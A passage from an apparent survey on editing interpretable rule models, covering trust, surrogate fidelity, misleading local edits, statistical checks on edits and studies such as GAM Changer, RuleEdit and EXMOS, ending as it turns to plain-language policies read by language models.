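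Attention to errors may explain part of the remaining difference. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In the face experiments, all the extra work participants did was to correct mistakes. Participants in the email experiments named words for every email, including those the sorter got right, so their work drew less attention to its failures. A user who opens a rule editor because of a wrong decision is more like a participant in the face experiments.

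The third possible factor is whether users can see that their change worked. Some support comes from studies of human teams that Honeycutt and colleagues review, in which people trusted a decision-maker more when their input was considered and less when it was ignored. Users of computer systems can also become more frustrated when their feedback changes nothing than when they can't give any. Teso and colleagues list two related design principles from earlier work, which are that a system should honour every piece of feedback and show users what it did.

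However, the 2026 face experiment gives this explanation little support. If people were disappointed that the program had not learned from them, those who expected updates should have trusted it less than those who did not, but there was no significant difference. Those who expected updates may not have been very convinced that the program was learning, since they gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it correctly used their feedback.

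When participants rated their trust could matter more. Those in the email experiments did so while still waiting for the promised improvement, whereas those in the face experiments had already been through three rounds. A rule editor could raise trust at first, but users could lose that trust later if their edits don't help. A study with a single session would not detect this decline.

The effect of an edit should be easy to see in a plain rule list. The lender can lower the minimum age from 30 to 26 and immediately see a 28-year-old's refusal become an approval. With FROTE, the user has to wait for retraining, and the answer may still not change. This suggests that editing would raise trust more when the model consists of the rules themselves, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of system.

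### Controls that do nothing

People may trust a model more because they can change it, even if their changes don't make it better. Smith-Renner and colleagues' study showed this problem. Among people who gave feedback to the weak sorter, 82 per cent expected it to get a particular email right that it had previously got wrong, although the sorter had not changed. The feedback did improve the sorter when the researchers applied it later, so some of the extra trust would have been justified for the improved version, which these people had not used.

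People can expect a model to improve even when they have no means of changing it. Of the people who gave the weak sorter no feedback, 53 per cent also expected it to correct the same email. Some thought that programs simply learn from experience. The participants who sorted textbook passages also thought the model had improved when it had not, whether or not they had given feedback. A user's impression that a model has improved since an edit is therefore poor evidence that it has.

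Control can also change how people judge the same output. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, Parra and Brusilovsky (2015) let some users of a system that recommended academic papers adjust the weights behind its recommendations. These users rated the same recommendations as more relevant, and tended to accept recommendations immediately after making an adjustment.

The forecasting experiments turned out better because the model forecast more accurately than most of the people using it, so relying on it more was likely to help them. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues replaced the model's forecasts with those of a previous participant who had no expertise. People were again more willing to use the forecasts when they could modify them, so the appeal of control evidently doesn't depend on the model being good.

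Edits can also make a model worse, as manual editing did in the CoExplain study, at least on the original data. If people rely more on a model because they built its rules, they could rely on it most just after their edits have made it worse.

An editing control can have no effect even when researchers haven't designed it to deceive users. Suppose a loan officer changes 30 to 26 in a surrogate rule, and the overlay applies the edit as a soft constraint. Her screen now shows the new limit, but the network still refuses 28-year-old applicants, even when their ages are changed to 31. Before the edit, she knew the model followed the old policy, so she checked every refusal of an applicant under 30. After the edit, she believes she has fixed the problem and stops checking, so the network refuses applicants she would have approved by hand.

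## How can local edits give a false picture of the whole model?

A user can misjudge a model because the cases they see are a poor sample, or because an edit that works on those cases makes the model worse on others. Either problem can occur alone. A loan officer who has seen only well-handled applications may trust a bad model without ever editing it. Another may know the model's weaknesses well and still make an edit that, after retraining, leads to worse decisions about other applicants.

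### Cases that oversell the model

Choosing cases is riskiest when the program does it, as in active learning, where the user answers questions about the cases the program predicts with the least certainty. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) examines a version that also shows the model's answer to each case and a local explanation.

Suppose the lender's model is unsure about salaried applicants who earn around 50k, but refuses nearly all self-employed applicants with 99 per cent confidence, often wrongly. Active learning will show the loan officer the salaried applicants. The officer corrects a few answers, the model improves on that group, and soon the officer sees one right answer after another, each with a sensible reason. The officer doesn't see the self-employed applicants, because the model isn't uncertain about them. Researchers call such confident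 mistakes "unknown unknowns".

Popordanoska and colleagues call the resulting distortion narrative bias, and define it as:

narrative bias = (1/*T*) Σ *L*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − *R*

Here *x*ₜ is the case shown in round *t*, *L*ₜ(*x*ₜ) is the model's error on it, *T* is the number of rounds, and *R* is the final model's expected error over all cases. If the officer sees 40 applications and the model gets two of them wrong, but the final model gets 20 per cent of all applications wrong, the bias is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. A negative value means the model looks better than it is. The experiments used F1 scores instead of errors, which reverses the sign, so a positive value there means the model looks better than it is.

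They demonstrated the problem on an artificial dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters on a grid. A classifier that starts with a handful of examples has data from only a few of the clusters. According to *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, the program then keeps requesting labels for points at the edges of the red clusters it has already found. It learns those areas well but leaves other clusters unexplored, some of them even after 140 requests.

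### Showing the user all the rules

Popordanoska and colleagues' remedy is to let the user choose the cases, guided by a global explanation:

1. The program fits a small decision tree to the model's answers and turns it into rules, usually between 5 and 30.
2. The user looks for a wrong rule and supplies a case that contradicts it.
3. The program adds the case to the training data, retrains the model and derives new rules.

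One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicted death for patients aged 38.5 to 48.5 with an alkaline phosphate level above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule without waiting for the program to show a patient of that age. But the user doesn't edit the rule directly, and retraining may not change the model as intended.

On the artificial dataset, the remedy produced a much better classifier. The table gives averages over 100 rounds.

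| How the next case was chosen | F1 on test cases | F1 on shown cases minus F1 on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 0.52 | +0.34 |
| Uncertain and typical of the data | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| Equal numbers from each class, no explanation | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| Mistakes found through the rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

The bias was far less common in ordinary data. On 12 of 15 public datasets, asking about the most uncertain cases made the model look worse than it was, because those cases were harder than average. On the other three, it made the model look better than it was, but by no more than 0.08. This exaggeration became large only after Popordanoska and colleagues added unknown unknowns to the datasets. They divided each dataset into 100 clusters, reversed the labels in ten of them, and gave the altered cases 25 times the normal weight. All the competing methods then made the model look better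 than it was on all 15 datasets. Some of the reported gaps are as large as 17.89, which is impossible for a difference between two ordinary F1 scores, so their size is hard to interpret.

With the altered data, the rule-guided method had the best or joint-best F1 score on seven of the 15 datasets. On one of the others, it scored 0.77 while the best competitor scored 0.85. Popordanoska and colleagues summarize the results more favorably, writing that the method matched or beat its competitors on all 15 datasets.

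The experiments also used a simulated user instead of people. It knew the right answers, usually picked the least accurate rule, and supplied a mistake that the rule covered. This is why the last column of the table is so negative. If every supplied case is a mistake, F1 on those cases is about zero, and subtracting the test score of 0.70 gives roughly −0.70. The number confirms that the simulated user found mistakes, but it does not measure what a person would believe after reading the rules. The method still worked when the simulated user picked rules less carefully, but that user could still recognise a mistake every time.

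### What a global explanation can miss

The rules in this method are a surrogate, so correcting all of them may not fully correct the model. Popordanoska and colleagues give a bound for this. Let *h* be the model and *g* its surrogate, and let *h*\* and *g*\* be the ideal model and its surrogate. If *L* is the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree, then:

*L*(*h*, *h*\*) ≤ *L*(*h*, *g*) + *L*(*g*, *g*\*) + *L*(*g*\*, *h*\*)

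Suppose both surrogates have a fidelity of 95 per cent, and the user has corrected the rules until *g* and *g*\* are identical. The middle term is zero and the other two are 5 per cent each, so the model can still be wrong on up to 10 per cent of cases, even though a user who looks only at the rules will see nothing left to fix.

People can also misread a global explanation without noticing. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), participants found global explanations wordier than local ones and made more mistakes about which features mattered, but they did not rate the global explanations as significantly harder to understand.

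Accurate explanations can also mislead people who read more into them than they contain. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested four kinds of explanation, all faithful to the model, on 200 people. Some participants drew overconfident conclusions about things the explanations did not specify. A loan officer who sees that age decided one refusal might make the same mistake by assuming that age matters equally for every applicant.

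Combining local and global explanations may work better than choosing between them. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted whether a classifier would label an image "zebra". Those who saw both kinds of explanation were right 82 per cent of the time, significantly more often than those who saw only global ones. This suggests that a rule editor should display all the rules, with examples of the cases that each one decides.

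### A local gain that lowers overall accuracy

Even a user with an accurate picture of the model can make it worse. Suppose a loan officer notices that the model handles self-employed applicants badly. They make up 10 per cent of applicants, and the model is right about 60 per cent of them and 85 per cent of everyone else. The officer edits a rule and the program retrains the model. For 1,000 applicants, the result might be:

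| | Applicants | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 100 | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) | +30 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 765 (85%) | 720 (80%) | −45 |
| All | 1,000 | 825 (82.5%) | 810 (81%) | −15 |

The officer sees accuracy rise by 30 percentage points in one group, but overall accuracy has dropped from 82.5 to 81 per cent. The other group is nine times larger, so a fall of just over 3.3 points there is enough to cancel the gain.

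Spot checks are unlikely to reveal the loss. If the officer checks 20 of the other applicants, she can expect about 17 right answers before the edit and 16 after it, and chance alone often produces a difference of one. An automatic check can also miss the loss. FROTE weights the two groups equally during its search, so its accuracy-based score would rise from 72.5 to 85 with this edit, and FROTE would keep the change.

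The edit may still be worthwhile, for instance if the lender has been treating self-employed people unfairly. But the lender should make that choice knowing that 45 more people outside the group will get a wrong decision.

### Small edits that looked like progress

In the loan example, the officer checks the wrong group. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) found that a score can mislead users even when it comes from a random sample of all cases. The researchers recruited 25 people with experience or training in machine learning to improve a random forest that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It was trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and phrases as features.

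Each participant decided whether the program should keep or drop each of 56 words. The screen showed the word, ten examples of its use, and the program's F1 score with and without it, measured on a development set, a separate sample of 100 reviews. Whenever a participant dropped a word, the program retrained. Wu and colleagues then measured the effect of all 56 decisions on 2,500 reviews that nobody had used for feedback.

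| | Before the decisions | After the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the 100 development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| F1 on the 2,500 test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw the program improve by four points, but the improvement did not carry over to new reviews, probably because they kept testing their edits on the same 100 reviews. Dropping a word can raise the score slightly by luck even if it makes no real difference. A user who keeps the lucky changes and rejects the unlucky ones will push the score up without improving the program. On 100 reviews, four points is only about four more correct answers.

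Participants didn't follow the score closely. Their decisions agreed with it for about 30 of the 56 words, compared with about 28 if their decisions had been unrelated to it. They gave much more weight to how positive or negative a word sounded, as did 100 online workers in a related experiment with invented scores. So even slight attention to a score may be enough to make it misleading.

Wu and colleagues write that the practitioners degraded the model, but its 1.1-point drop on the test reviews was not statistically significant. Some participants improved their program and others made it worse, and the researchers could not determine why. It is safer to conclude that the visible gain was false and that the edits made no difference on average.

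Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, algorithms and editing strategies. None of the three ways of deciding which changes to accept had a significant overall effect. One strategy was to go through misclassified documents, changing features until each was classified correctly. They expected this strategy to do the most damage, but it did no worse than the others.

The amount of data mattered more. Edits tended to help when the program had 500 documents for training and development, and to hurt when it had 5,000. As in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiments with a weak and a strong email sorter, the weaker model had more to gain from feedback. Dropping a word is a cruder change than editing a rule, so these results suggest that edits in rule editors could also hurt, but they don't test this directly.

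### Counting the same evidence twice

Users' feedback can also repeat evidence the model has already used. Suppose a program finds a pattern in its training data that is partly due to chance, and shows it to an expert, who finds it plausible and confirms it. If the program treats the confirmation as independent support, it becomes too confident in the pattern.

In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017), Daee, Peltola and colleagues tested a way to correct for this. They asked 48 university students and researchers to use sliders to estimate how likely each of 70 keywords was to help predict the star ratings of kitchen products. The sliders started at zero for some participants and at the program's own estimates, based on 500 reviews, for the others.

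The slider's starting position influenced people's answers. The program gave "heavy" a 20 per cent chance of being relevant. People who saw that estimate answered 36 per cent on average, while those whose slider started at zero answered 52 per cent. Across all keywords, the correlation between people's answers and the program's estimates was 0.46 for those who saw the estimates and 0.33 for those who did not.

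Daee and colleagues' correction removes the part of a person's answer that came from the program. They assumed that people combine the program's estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the initial odds by the strength of the new evidence. For the phrase "buy this", the program's estimate was 70 per cent, and people who saw it answered 77 per cent on average. The odds rose from 2.33 to 3.35, so people's own knowledge multiplied them by only 1.43. A program that treats the 77 per cent as independent evidence instead multiplies 2.33 by 3.35 and gets 89 per cent, which is higher than both its original estimate and people's average answer.

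The feedback was useful even without the correction. The average squared error on 4,649 new reviews fell from 1.835 to 1.744 with the uncorrected answers and to 1.705 with the corrected ones, so double counting removed about 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The correction improved the results for all 22 people whose answers were corrected, including the ten who said they had not paid much attention to the program's estimates.

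Rule editors carry the same risk when they show users thresholds learned from data. If a loan officer leaves "income > 50k" unchanged, she may know that 50k is the right limit or have no better number in mind. A program that treats the unedited threshold as expert advice will give it too much weight.

### RuleEdit: better decisions before any editing

A newer study by Lee and Teo examined both reliance and editing using RuleEdit, the 2026 tool for assessing stroke patients' movements. The 21 participants were nine therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation and 12 novices, who were students or other health workers. They watched videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth and judged how well each patient moved. A neural network gave its own assessment, along with a confidence score and the features that had most influenced the assessment.

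In the first phase, participants judged each case themselves, saw the network's answer and then made a final decision, without editing anything. In one condition, they also saw a table that listed the outputs of three simple rules and marked any that differed from the network's answer. Each participant judged 14 cases per condition, and the network was wrong on four of them.

| | Network's answer only | With rule warnings |
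|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the network's answer | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Right network answers accepted | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| Wrong network answers accepted | 58.4% | 37.9% |
| Calibration (difference between the two rows above) | 29.7 points | 57.4 points |

The warnings almost doubled calibration, measured as in the earlier loan example. People accepted more of the network's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, which a general rise or fall in trust could not have produced. The share of decisions in which someone gave up a right judgement after seeing the network's answer fell from 8.3 to 3.7 per cent. But participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

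This is good evidence that readable rules can help people decide when to rely on a model, but the benefit came from reading the rules rather than editing them. The rules may also have been unusually good. Lee and Teo report 91 per cent performance for the three rules together, compared with F1 scores of 81 to 83 per cent for the network. They selected the rules by their performance on held-out patients, which may have inflated that figure, much as Wu and colleagues' participants inflated their development scores. If those patients also appeared in the study's videos, the warnings carried some information about the right answers.

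### RuleEdit: better for one patient, worse for the rest

In the second phase, participants corrected labels, selected rules and changed thresholds. They made six rule edits across three cases in each condition, mostly on cases where the network was wrong or they disagreed with it. Before accepting an edit, they always saw a forecast of how performance would change. In one condition they also saw a map of the cases before and after the edit, with similar cases close together.

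| Change in performance, in points | Forecast only | Forecast and map |
|---|---|---|
| Edits applied to one patient | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Edits applied across patients | +2.38 | −5.05 |

With the map, people made edits that were far better for the patient in question but worse for patients in general, and both differences were statistically significant. Therapists had this problem as well as novices. The therapists' result across patients fell from +5.58 to −2.95, and the novices' fell from 0 to −6.46.

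The gain for single patients is partly due to the low scores from which the editing began. A score can rise by 36 points only if it starts at 64 or below, so these edits must have been made for patients on whom the network did much worse than its usual 81 to 83 per cent. The same rules would have had less to correct for patients on whom it did better.

The forecast gave some information about other patients. When a user corrected a label, it gave separate estimates of the effect on that patient and on all patients. When a user changed a rule, it combined the rule's output with the network's and estimated the change in performance on held-out cases. But it estimated only one proposed edit at a time, so it did not show the combined effect of edits for several patients in the same model. Lee and Teo worked that out only after the study.

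The map was also limited because the program used the edited labels to arrange it. This method tends to draw cases with the same label together, so an edit can make the map look tidier even if the new labels are wrong. Lee and Teo treat the map as an extra check on whether an edit fits similar cases. The map shows how an edit regroups the cases, but users still need the correct answers to know whether the new grouping is better.

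Some of the harm probably came from real differences between patients. When Lee and Teo retrained the network on everyone's corrected labels, its performance changed little on range of motion (+1.99 points at best) but fell by at least 14.92 points on compensation (using the wrong part of the body to complete a movement). They note that therapists must judge compensation patient by patient. A threshold that suits someone who leans forward may be wrong for someone who lifts a shoulder.

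It is less clear how much of the fall to −5.05 came from the rules, because Lee and Teo use "global" both for retraining on pooled labels and for applying one patient's rules to other patients, and their main results do not separate the two. The result is a good reason to test such edits before pooling them, but not to avoid rules that apply to a single patient.

Edits can also do little harm elsewhere but still fail to carry over to other questions. *PersonaEdit* (2026) adjusted a model to match individual users' answers, without using rules. Accuracy rose by an average of 49.58 points on the questions used for editing, but by only 1.60 points on other questions about the same topic, where it fell in four of ten cases. On other topics, it rose by 3.54 points and fell in one case. Someone who tested the edited model only on the original questions would greatly overestimate how well it matched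 users' answers in general.

### Can this happen when the rules are the model?

In a plain rule list, an edit cannot spoil decisions outside the cases it affects, so the loss among the 900 other applicants could not happen in the same way. But the affected cases may include many people the user has never considered. Changing one condition can affect many cases at once, which Teso and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also means one bad edit can do a lot of damage.

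A loan officer might lower the minimum age for approval from 30 to 26 because one 28-year-old clearly deserved a loan. If the edit gets 20 more people approved and 12 of them cannot repay, it has corrected eight decisions but turned 12 correct rejections into mistakes. The officer correctly predicted who the edit would affect but was wrong to think it would improve the decisions.

A poor sample of cases can mislead users of pure rule models too. They can read every rule, but someone with 40 rules may read only the ones behind the decisions she reviews. If none of those decisions involve self-employed applicants, she may never read the rule that refuses them. Unlike the user of a neural network, she could find that rule without waiting for such a case.

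Repeated checks against the same data are just as risky with rules. In the CoExplain study, Chen and colleagues found that people who edited without the program's help changed the structure of their trees first, then kept making small changes to thresholds in later rounds, with an accuracy score visible throughout. With enough small changes, some will raise that score by chance, and people can't tell which ones by reading the rules.

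## When does an edit deserve trust?

A better accuracy score can be luck, and people can feel more confident after an edit that changed nothing. An edit deserves more trust if it passes six checks:

1. The displayed rule matches the model in the edited region, meaning the cases whose answers the editor wants to change.
2. The editor knows which cases the edit affects.
3. The results hold on cases that nobody used to choose the edit, both inside and outside the region.
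4. Someone has settled any conflicts with other rules.
5. The belief behind the edit is correct.
6. The edit survives retraining, and users can undo it.

A plain rule list automatically passes the first check, and its rules limit whom an edit can affect. A method that retrains the model, such as FROTE, needs all six checks.

### Fidelity where the edit applies

Someone editing a rule needs it to describe the model accurately in one region, but a fidelity figure is an average over all cases. Suppose a lender's surrogate has a fidelity of 97 per cent on 1,000 applicants, so it disagrees with the model about 30 of them. A loan officer edits a rule for a region that holds 50 of those applicants. If all 30 disagreements fall there, the surrogate matches the model on only 20 of the 50, a fidelity of 40 per cent in that region.

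If a surrogate has an overall fidelity *F*, its fidelity in a region that holds a share *p* of the cases could be as low as 1 − (1 − *F*)/*p*, or zero if the region holds no more cases than there are disagreements. For example, if a change from 30 to 26 affects only 25 of the 1,000 applicants, the surrogate could be wrong about all of them.

This is the worst case, and measured gaps are usually much smaller. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that surrogates generally had the lowest fidelity for minority demographic groups. On income data, a decision tree that scored 96.1 per cent on one measure of fidelity still had a gap of 4.5 points between groups on another measure. A rule edit can apply to a much smaller group than these, so the gap could be wider. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, which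 would warn an editor before she changes a rule there.

The editor should run the model on cases from the region the rule covers and count how often its predictions match the displayed rule. Doing this before the edit shows whether the model follows the old rule. The editor should repeat the test afterwards because, if the new rule is only a soft constraint, the model's predictions can still contradict it.

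### Listing the affected cases

The lender can find the affected cases by running the old and new versions on the same recent applications and listing every answer that changed. EluciDebug did this on a small scale. After each action, it put a grey background behind any message whose predicted folder had just changed.

The list is more useful if the officer first writes down whom she expects on it. If she expects only people aged 27 to 30 and finds a 45-year-old, she has misunderstood either the rule or how the edit changes the model. The list can still miss people, because it includes only the kinds of applicant in the file.

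### What 30 clean cases prove

Suppose the officer tests the edited model on 30 random cases from the region and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is *π*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *π*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a clean test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

*π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

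*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small drug trials, where a lack of side effects can make a treatment look safer than it is. The limit is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 10 per cent for 30 cases.

| Random cases without an error | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
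| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The cases have to come from the group in question. If the officer draws 30 from all applicants, she can expect only one or two from a region that holds 5 per cent of them, and she has a 21 per cent chance of getting none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the 3/*n* rule also works for subgroups, so the lender can apply it separately inside and outside the region.

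The sample from outside the region should usually be the larger one. Of the next 1,000 applicants, 50 fall inside the region and 950 outside. If the officer checks 30 cases inside and finds no errors, up to about five of the 50 decisions could still be wrong. If she checks 30 outside and finds no errors, the edit could still have made up to about 90 correct answers wrong among the 950. She would need to check 299 outside cases without finding an error to bring that number below ten. In a plain rule list, she can skip the outside sample because the edit cannot change those answers.

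She also needs fresh cases for each attempt. If she tries 20 edits, each with an error rate of 9.5 per cent, and tests each on 30 cases, she should expect one to show no errors by luck.

### Conflicts with other rules

An editor can often tell from the conditions alone whether two rules can conflict. The loan rule needs its bankruptcy exception because someone can be both over 26 and bankrupt. But a rule for people over 26 can't conflict with one for people under 21, because nobody meets both conditions.

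The editor has to check for conflicts between rules after each edit. Suppose another rule refuses everyone under 28. The loan rule didn't overlap with it when the age limit was 30, but lowering the limit to 26 makes both rules apply to a 27-year-old. If no current applicant is 27, the conflict won't appear in a list of affected cases, so the editor also has to compare the rules' conditions.

### GAM Changer edits curves instead of rules

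Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, described GAM Changer, an editor with several of these checks built in. It works on generalised additive models, which have a curve for each feature. The model looks up the applicant's value on each curve and adds the results:

*s* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

In a model with two possible answers, the probability of the first is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is the score. Raising the age curve between 26 and 30 adds the same amount to the score of everyone of a given age in that range, whatever their income or education. Because the curves are the model itself, there is no question of whether they represent it faithfully. But as with the weights in EluciDebug, a user can't tell from one curve whose answer will change.

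The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with the value at either end, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy for all the loaded cases, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. It also ranks features by how much the selected cases differ from the training data. It records every edit with a time and a note on the reasons, and users can return to any earlier version. They must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

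Two physicians on the research team used the tool with their colleagues on models for sepsis and pneumonia. The pneumonia model was trained on the records of 14,199 patients to predict the risk of dying. It gave people over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The team doubted this and raised the risk for people over 100 to that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and turned two correct predictions into false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, which a user could easily overlook, but the figures for the 28 affected patients made the change visible. The feature list also showed that these patients were disproportionately women.

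In the sepsis model, based on 26,564 children, the predicted risk dipped at some high temperatures. The physician removed the dips because a sick child with one of those temperatures might not get treatment. He preferred false alarms to missed cases, and Wang and colleagues note that the opposite preference would make sense in prostate cancer screening.

These sessions fall short on the third check because the tool calculated its figures from random samples of the training data, not from unseen patients. Wang and colleagues planned to study the edited sepsis model in a large hospital, and they consider performance in actual use more important than accuracy on past data.

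### Is the editor right?

Testing an edit on past data can be misleading if using the model would change what happens to people. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because they had received care earlier. If a hospital used this prediction to decide whom to admit, it might deny them the care that had kept their risk low. Wang and colleagues set the effect of asthma to zero. This edit could make the model score worse on old records, because patients with asthma did die less often.

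In a newer example, experts overruled a pattern that may have been informative. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited an additive model that predicted where the ground would spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model treated very shallow groundwater as a sign of lower risk, although wet ground normally spreads more easily. Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to a river, and changed parts of the related terms for pairs of features.

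Accuracy on test sites fell from 80 to 75 per cent after the edits. They corrected the model's answers for 56 sites and introduced errors for 109, so they changed about 15 per cent of the answers, three times the net fall in accuracy. Of the 109 new errors, 78 were false alarms.

Hsiao and colleagues call this an acceptable trade-off for a model consistent with physics. But they suspect that the original pattern came from something missing from the data, such as soil type. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 metres deep, and the ground spread at only two of them. If the soil at the other 19 was too firm to spread, the experts' view of groundwater, though right in general, was wrong for these sites.

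The asthma edit is better justified than the earthquake edits because admission decisions can change how soon a patient gets care, while using the Christchurch model doesn't change the soil. The earthquake edits might still help in a city with different soil. A test on another earthquake could show whether they do, but the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training data.

An editor can therefore test a belief by turning it into a prediction before making the edit. The loan officer might predict that applicants aged 27 to 30 who meet the other conditions repay as often as those over 30. If the prediction fails, she should look for a missing factor before overruling the data. Testing a prediction takes time in lending, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It may first have to approve a limited number of younger applicants and wait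 to see whether they repay.

### Seven principles that conflict

Kulesza and colleagues designed EluciDebug around seven principles of what they call explanatory debugging. Three concern explanations, which should be accurate, leave out nothing important and not overwhelm the user. The other four concern corrections. Users should be able to make them directly in the explanation and to reverse them, and the system should always honour them and show their effects, even small ones.

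The first three principles conflict with each other. An explanation that presents a neural network as a decision tree is easier to read but less accurate, and one that lists ten of 10,000 features leaves out most of the model. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this conflict by choosing a simple model that started with only ten words, an approach that works only where a simple model is good enough. In their tests, using up to 50 words hadn't improved the model's accuracy.

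Corrections are hard to honour because new data can dilute them. EluciDebug estimates how typical a word is of a folder from the number of times it occurs there, plus an extra number that the user can raise. Suppose "playoffs" occurs twice in the hockey folder and the user's edit adds eight, so that the edit supplies eight of the total of ten. If the word later occurs 72 times, those eight would be only a tenth of the total, so EluciDebug raises the extra number to 288 to keep the original ratio. But a mistaken edit also keeps its relative weight until the user notices and reverses it.

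The lender can check whether an edit has survived by saving the affected cases and running them through the model again after each retraining. Edits made with GAM Changer would need this check too, because retraining on the same pneumonia records would probably bring back the asthma effect.

EluciDebug let users undo any number of changes to its words. To be able to undo an edit that involved retraining, the lender has to save the old model, since restoring the old rule and retraining may produce a different one. Undoing an edit also doesn't reverse the decisions already made under it, so a lender that finds a mistake after a month needs a record of which applicants the edited rule approved or refused.

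### EXMOS: which explanations helped?

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested whether fuller explanations help people improve a model or overwhelm them. They gave 70 healthcare workers and trainees 15 minutes to improve a diabetes model. Participants could change the training data by dropping features, excluding patients outside a chosen range or accepting automatic corrections, and then retrain the model, but they could not edit its rules.

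One group saw explanations of the data, such as the spread of values and possible errors. Another saw explanations of the model (surrogate rules and the importance of each feature). The third saw both, and 88.8 per cent of its members raised the model's accuracy. This group's final models were significantly more accurate than those of either other group, but its members also found the task significantly more demanding.

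Bhattacharya and colleagues report that 59.25 per cent of the data group and 40 per cent of the model group succeeded. These percentages don't fit the group sizes of 25 and 27, but they would fit if they were swapped (16 of 27 and 10 of 25). In either case, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

In separate interviews with 30 people, 16 found explanations of the model alone insufficient or hard to act on. One said that accuracy had risen but she didn't understand why. Users of rule editors that change the model through its training data, as FROTE does, may therefore need to see the data as well as the rules. The accuracy gains are less certain, because participants could retrain repeatedly and keep the version with the highest test score, which favours changes that raised the score by chance.

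Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared manual changes with automatic corrections among 74 healthcare workers. Of those with manual control, 84 per cent improved the model, compared with 67 per cent of those who could only choose automatic corrections. Stated trust did not change significantly in either group and was not significantly linked to the final model's accuracy. Asking editors how much they trust the result therefore cannot replace the six checks.

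### Who should approve an edit that affects other people?

A nurse who edits a hospital's diabetes model affects patients she will never meet, whereas someone who edits their own email sorter affects only themselves. Of the ten people in the EXMOS interviews who saw only explanations of the model, six worried that wrong changes could lead to poor predictions. One interviewee suggested that staff propose changes and a responsible panel of nurses and doctors try them out before accepting or declining them. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend such a panel, and the 2025 follow-up adds oversight by AI specialists. Neither study tested whether a panel catches bad edits.

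Some companies already have a form of approval. One of the seven data scientists Wang and colleagues interviewed worked at a company where a legal compliance team decided which features a model could use. Another liked that GAM Changer's edit history could serve as a record for auditors, but worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want".

Reviewers with the same training may share the same mistaken belief. Other earthquake engineers might well have approved the groundwater edit, because it follows textbook physics. It makes more sense to divide the review. A data specialist can check fidelity, affected cases and results on unseen cases, while a subject expert who did not propose the edit examines the belief behind it.

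Other edits express a policy choice that data cannot settle. The seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a loan model that gave people with almost no debt a slightly lower chance of repaying. Five thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, and one explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." The person responsible for the lender's policy should make that decision after seeing how many applicants it affects.

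Whoever approves an edit should also state where it applies. With a tool like RuleEdit, a therapist might approve a threshold for one patient. Before using it for all patients, a panel might test it together with other edits, which RuleEdit's preview did not do.

Wang and colleagues also want people affected by edited models to help write the guidelines for editing, since they may know about factors the model leaves out. For example, a self-employed applicant can explain why her income varies from month to month, which neither the loan officer nor the data specialist could learn from the rules.

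## What changes when the rules are plain language read by a language model?

A formal rule has a fixed meaning, so a program that compares the applicant's age with 26 gets the same result every time. A language model has to interpret a written instruction, and its interpretation can vary between applicants or between two readings of the same application.

Anyone who can write a sentence can edit a plain-language policy. But the model interprets the whole policy again for each applicant, so the lender can no longer prove, as it could with a rule list, which applicants an edit can affect.

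### The loan rule with a vague term

Suppose the lender replaces its rule list with this text: "Refuse anyone who is bankrupt. Approve anyone over 26 with a Master's degree and a good income. Approve anyone who earns more than 200k. Refuse everyone else."

The words "a good income" have replaced "income > 50k". Six of the ten applicants from the earlier table should get the same decision however the model interprets the new wording: A is too young, C and I are bankrupt, E and J have no Master's degree, and G earns 210k. The decisions for the other four depend on which incomes the model counts as good.

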